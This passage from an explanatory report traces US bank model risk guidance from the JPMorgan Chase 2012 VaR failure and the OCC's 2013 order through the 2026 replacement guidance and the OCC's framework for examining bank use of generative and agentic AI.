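Process verification could have caught this, and so could a test of the old and new models against the same outcomes. The office's VaR was the loss it should have exceeded on one day in twenty. Under a normal distribution, losses exceed half that amount on about one day in five. A model that reported half the correct VaR would therefore have about twelve exceptions in 60 trading days instead of three, so a few months of past data would probably have exposed the error.

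The failure to change the limits is harder to match to a provision. The agencies included limits among the responsibilities of control staff, but they did not tell banks anywhere in the guidance to reconsider a risk limit after replacing the model that measures the risk. In its order, the OCC told JPMorgan Chase to make sure its limits were adequate to protect it from unacceptable risk.

The bank was also short of critics with the influence and competence the agencies had wanted. CFO reports that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the investment office. The office seldom convened its risk committee, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions.

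The Federal Reserve also criticized how the bank carried out most of the other roles, in findings quoted by American Banker's *Are Regulatory Orders Against JPMorgan Just a Slap on the Wrist*. It found weak oversight of model validation, deficiencies in internal audit's assessment of the office's controls, and senior managers who did not raise problems in a way that let the board consider them properly. A committee of the bank's directors later recommended more systematic reports to the board's risk committee on significant model risk and model approval, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the securities regulator. The agencies had asked in 2011 for regular reports to the board on significant model risk.

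The case is weak evidence about whether the guidance worked. JPMorgan Chase's independent review group approved a faulty model, so having such a group was not enough. But the bank also neglected several other things the agencies had asked for, so its losses do not show whether the guidance works when followed in full. Nor can a single scandal show how many faulty models validators stopped elsewhere, since those models caused no losses for anyone to investigate.

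Even a correct model might not have prevented the losses. Validation can make a warning more reliable, but someone still has to make the traders reduce their holdings. The old model produced a warning in January, and the office replaced the model. The OCC found that the office later breached other risk limits, and that the bank's control groups did not intervene effectively while the office substantially increased its positions.

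The OCC issued its order on 14 January 2013, the same day that the Federal Reserve (2013) announced one against the parent company. The OCC found violations of the capital rule for trading risk and "unsafe or unsound banking practices", and it listed inadequate model risk management among the deficiencies and unsafe practices. It cited the 2011 guidance as part of the remedy, not as a rule the bank had broken. The bank had ninety days to submit a plan that would ensure, among other things, compliance with Bulletin 2011-12. Because the order was legally enforceable, the bank was now obliged to do what the agencies had said all banks "should" do.

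Parts of the order were more specific than the guidance. The OCC required the bank to list every unapproved model it used, to search at least once a year for models that did not meet the new requirements, and to keep disapproved models out of use unless a senior official authorised an exception in writing. It wanted reviewers to have explicit authority to challenge developers and told the bank to prevent "undue reliance on the model developer's input". It also barred the developers and users of spreadsheets for checking the prices of the bank's trades from validating them. In September 2013 the OCC fined the bank $300 million over the same trading.

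## How the guidance became the baseline and was replaced

The OCC's 2013 order required one bank to follow the 2011 guidance. Other banks could still legally depart from it, and it did not cover banks supervised by the FDIC. Over the following years, the agencies extended the guidance to more banks, and many bankers came to treat it as a set of requirements.

### The spread to other institutions

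The OCC extended the guidance in January 2012 to federal savings associations, which specialise in home mortgages. The FDIC adopted it on 7 June 2017 with only technical changes. In *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), the FDIC explained that many of its banks were relying more heavily on models for work such as valuation and stress testing. It also wanted banks to face consistent expectations whichever agency supervised them.

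The FDIC did not expect the guidance to apply to institutions with less than $1 billion in total assets. These institutions typically used models in simple ways, and older guidance already covered the models they usually had, such as those for interest-rate risk. A smaller institution still came under the guidance if its use of models was significant or complex, or posed elevated risk. For example, a $900 million bank with one interest-rate model would have been exempt, but a $600 million bank that used its own scoring software to approve loans nationwide probably would not have been.

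In April 2021 the three agencies issued a joint statement about model risk in the systems banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. The OCC also had a booklet on model risk in its examiners' handbook. The OCC withdrew both documents in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the replacement guidance, and said there that the two had informed examiners' and banks' understanding of model risk.

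The guidance also influenced the supervision of institutions it did not cover. Credit unions, which are member-owned cooperatives, are supervised by the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), whose own model guidance dealt only with interest-rate risk. The NCUA's manual referred examiners to the bank agencies' guidance as optional best practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two sets of guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and recommended that the NCUA cover more kinds of model in more detail. The NCUA generally agreed, but CU Times (2025) reported that by July 2025 the agency had concluded that guidance for specific uses of AI would be more effective.

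Regulators in other countries wrote their own versions. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published model risk principles for banks in 2023. Their definition of a model closely follows the American wording but also covers qualitative outputs. Canada's bank regulator completed a guideline in 2025 that takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks.

### How guidance came to work like a rule

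When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written criticism in which they tell the bank to correct it. A bank that doesn't correct the weakness risks a lower supervisory rating or an enforcement order. These criticisms are confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many relied on the 2011 guidance.

In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the GAO whether SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not submitted it, and told the GAO that its supervisory letters do not bind institutions. The GAO accepted that the guidance was non-binding but concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that it was still a rule. The Act covers agency statements that set policy for the future, except agency procedures that do not substantially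 affect outsiders. The GAO found that this exception did not apply because the guidance could lead banks to change their internal operations and so had "a substantial impact on the regulated community". The decision concerned the Federal Reserve's duty to report to Congress and did not oblige banks to follow the guidance.

In September 2018, the agencies had tried to settle how far guidance bound banks by declaring that examiners would not criticise a bank for a "violation" of it. Two months later, banking groups petitioned the agencies to turn the declaration into a rule that would bind future officials. The agencies adopted matching rules in 2021, which took effect on 15 March for the OCC (2021), 1 April for the FDIC (2021) and 10 May for the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve confirmed in *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) that "non-compliance" with guidance would not lead to a matter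 requiring attention or an enforcement action.

The petitioners also wanted the agencies to limit such criticism to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe or unsound practices. The agencies refused because they wanted examiners to catch weak practices before they became illegal or unsafe. Examiners could still cite guidance for examples of good practice.

If the validator of the trading desk's VaR model earned a bonus from the desk's profits, an examiner under the 2021 rules could criticise the bonus, explain how it might lead the validator to approve a bad model, and cite SR 11-7 for an example of a better arrangement. The examiner could not criticise the bank for departing from SR 11-7, but the bank would have to make much the same change as if that criticism were allowed.

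One opponent of the rule thought this distinction would be difficult for "human beings to parse in practice" and would discourage examiners from raising problems. The Federal Reserve disagreed. Although a bank still took a risk by ignoring guidance, the Federal Reserve also declined to promise that following the examples in it would protect the bank from criticism, because examples are general and examiners must consider each bank's circumstances.

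Banks' practice could differ considerably from the text of the guidance, as the confusion over annual validation shows. In 2011 the agencies asked banks to review each model every year, but left the interval between full validations open. In *Model Risk Management* (2025), issued on 6 October 2025 as Bulletin 2025-26, the OCC acknowledged that some had taken this interval to be a year. Even small banks with simple operations had validated their models in full every year, or set up in-house modelling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The OCC did not say how many had done so.

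The OCC stated that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation by community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. It promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how extensively it validated its models, as long as the bank's decision was reasonable. It also promised to repeat this to its examiners, which suggests that some of them had been expecting annual validation. The bulletin came more than four years after the 2021 rule, so some small banks evidently still doubted that they had a choice.

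### Complaints and defences

Bankers' complaints were often about examiners. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, said the regulatory climate "often discourages, rather than incentivizes, responsible AI innovation", and blamed supervisors who sometimes applied outdated expectations, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that existing financial regulation was "well-positioned to accommodate AI", but wanted banks and examiners to share a clear understanding of what regulators expected. Both groups were discussing AI regulation in general, so their comments are only indirect evidence about the 2011 guidance.

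Ten days after the agencies replaced the guidance, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, said in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that supervisors had "expanded the scope of the previous guidance beyond its original purpose".

The case for the old guidance rested mainly on the financial crisis. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that banks' models before 2008 "confidently produced wrong results" without enough independent challenge, and that the 2011 guidance had been the governance standard ever since. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026) called the guidance "a durable foundation for governance, validation and effective challenge" but doubted that its definition of a model still suited systems that act with growing autonomy.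 Opponents of the 2021 rules had raised a related fear that delays in dealing with problems at large banks could lead to a wider crisis.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. A small bank may have wasted money by validating a simple model every year, while a large trading bank still needed the scrutiny. The agencies had told banks in 2011 to match their effort to the risk, so small banks were partly complaining that examiners and banks had not followed that advice.

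### The 2026 text

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC jointly issued the replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for the 2011 text. The table lists the main differences.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to produce estimates | Only a "complex" method based on statistical, economic or financial theories |
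| Size of bank | No threshold in the original; $1 billion for FDIC banks from 2017 | Mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
| Independence | Judged by actions and outcomes, with separate reporting lines as support | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's organisation |
| Non-compliance | Not addressed in the text; no criticism under the 2021 rules | No supervisory criticism |

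The new definition excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The FDIC had already said in 2017 that simple calculations were not models. The desk's VaR model would still count if "complex" includes a short formula, because it is based on a statistical theory about losses. The model behind JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses would also count, since running a statistical model on spreadsheets does not make it simple arithmetic. The lending officer's scorecard, which multiplies opinions by fixed weights, probably would not count. A bank could therefore remove a scorecard from the guidance's scope by replacing statistically estimated weights with weights its managers chose, even if the new weights predicted defaults less well.

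The agencies also narrowed model risk to adverse financial consequences, so damage to a bank's reputation no longer counts in itself.

The $30 billion threshold is thirty times the one the FDIC had used. As in 2017, a smaller bank may still fall within the guidance if it has significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because it does business outside traditional community banking. The FDIC says the guidance generally does not apply to models at smaller banks without significant exposure, while the OCC says it applies to all community banks, subject to its limitations.

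Banks may do little more with models they consider immaterial than identify them and watch for changes that would make them material. Banks can also use a model before validating it if there is an urgent business need and suitable controls are in place. The 2011 guidance allowed something similar. The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the agencies removed the term "model owner", the explicit duties of the board and much of the detail on development and validation.

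The replacement guidance kept effective challenge as a principle. It says the quality of validation does not depend on a bank's organisational structure, which resembles the 2011 principle that actions matter more than reporting lines. But it no longer specifies how a bank should pay and appraise its validators, and it mentions conflicting incentives only briefly.

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks already had the same protection under the 2011 guidance because of the 2021 rules, which the agencies cite in a footnote to that sentence. In the same footnote, they warn that they may still act against illegal conduct and against "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". In its own letter, the FDIC says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which leaves more room for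 an examiner to consider it alongside other evidence.

The OCC could still issue an order like the one it gave JPMorgan Chase in 2013, because that order did not rest on a breach of the guidance. The effect on routine examinations may be larger. Suppose nobody has reviewed the desk's correlation for three years and the desk has lost no money. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could cite the agreed benchmark of one year. Now the examiner has to show why three years is too long for this model.

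### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and agentic AI, which can act with some independence. Their stated reason was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default. Bowman said that the excluded technologies might need a different approach and that other risk management practices should support their adoption.

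The 2011 guidance arguably never covered some generative AI. A system that drafts a memo about a borrower produces no quantitative estimate, so it would have fallen outside the 2011 definition of a model, as a lending officer's written assessment did. If a bank asks the same system to rate the borrower from 1 to 100, the rating is a quantitative estimate, and the 2011 guidance would probably have covered it. The 2026 guidance does not, even if the bank uses the rating just as it would use a conventional credit score.

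Before the guidance was replaced, the bank agencies treated it as relevant to all kinds of AI. The GAO reported in May 2025 that the guidance's principles generally matched the leading practices for AI published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. The OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention about AI since fiscal year 2020. It had reviewed seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. It found that many managed their AI models satisfactorily, but some classified them as low risk, which could mean evaluating them less often.

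The American Bankers Association welcomed the 2026 guidance for making room for responsible innovation. The opinion piece in American Banker accepted that rigid application of the old guidance had slowed the adoption of large language models, but objected that the agencies had removed it without a replacement. It warned that a bank may run several agents in one process, so one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. The 2011 guidance had dealt with a similar problem under aggregate model risk. The piece also claimed that the GAO's decision gave SR 11-7 "full supervisory expectation", which goes further than the GAO did.

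Banks still had to manage the risks of the excluded systems. In the guidance, the agencies told them to use their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) made the same point to bankers. By June, regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited Reuters. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners had tools they could use without new rules.

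The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published that request.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC alone issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026, with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. A system does not have to outperform people for the term to apply.

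Several of the framework's sixteen components resemble parts of the 2011 guidance: a defined purpose, testing, documentation, performance monitoring, and internal audit with independent challenge. The OCC says the principles in its April guidance apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more applicable to the generative and agentic systems the April guidance excluded. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC considers some of the older model risk principles instructive for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of that work to systems that change quickly, give different answers to the same question or come from vendors.

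The OCC suggests ranking uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance could exclude that agent both as agentic AI and as rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. The OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation for the most consequential uses. It also distinguishes between a person who must approve an action before it happens and one who monitors the system and can intervene.

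The framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect them to use it to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But Morrison Foerster tells its clients that the document gives insight into what examiners may consider, so banks have a practical reason to study it.
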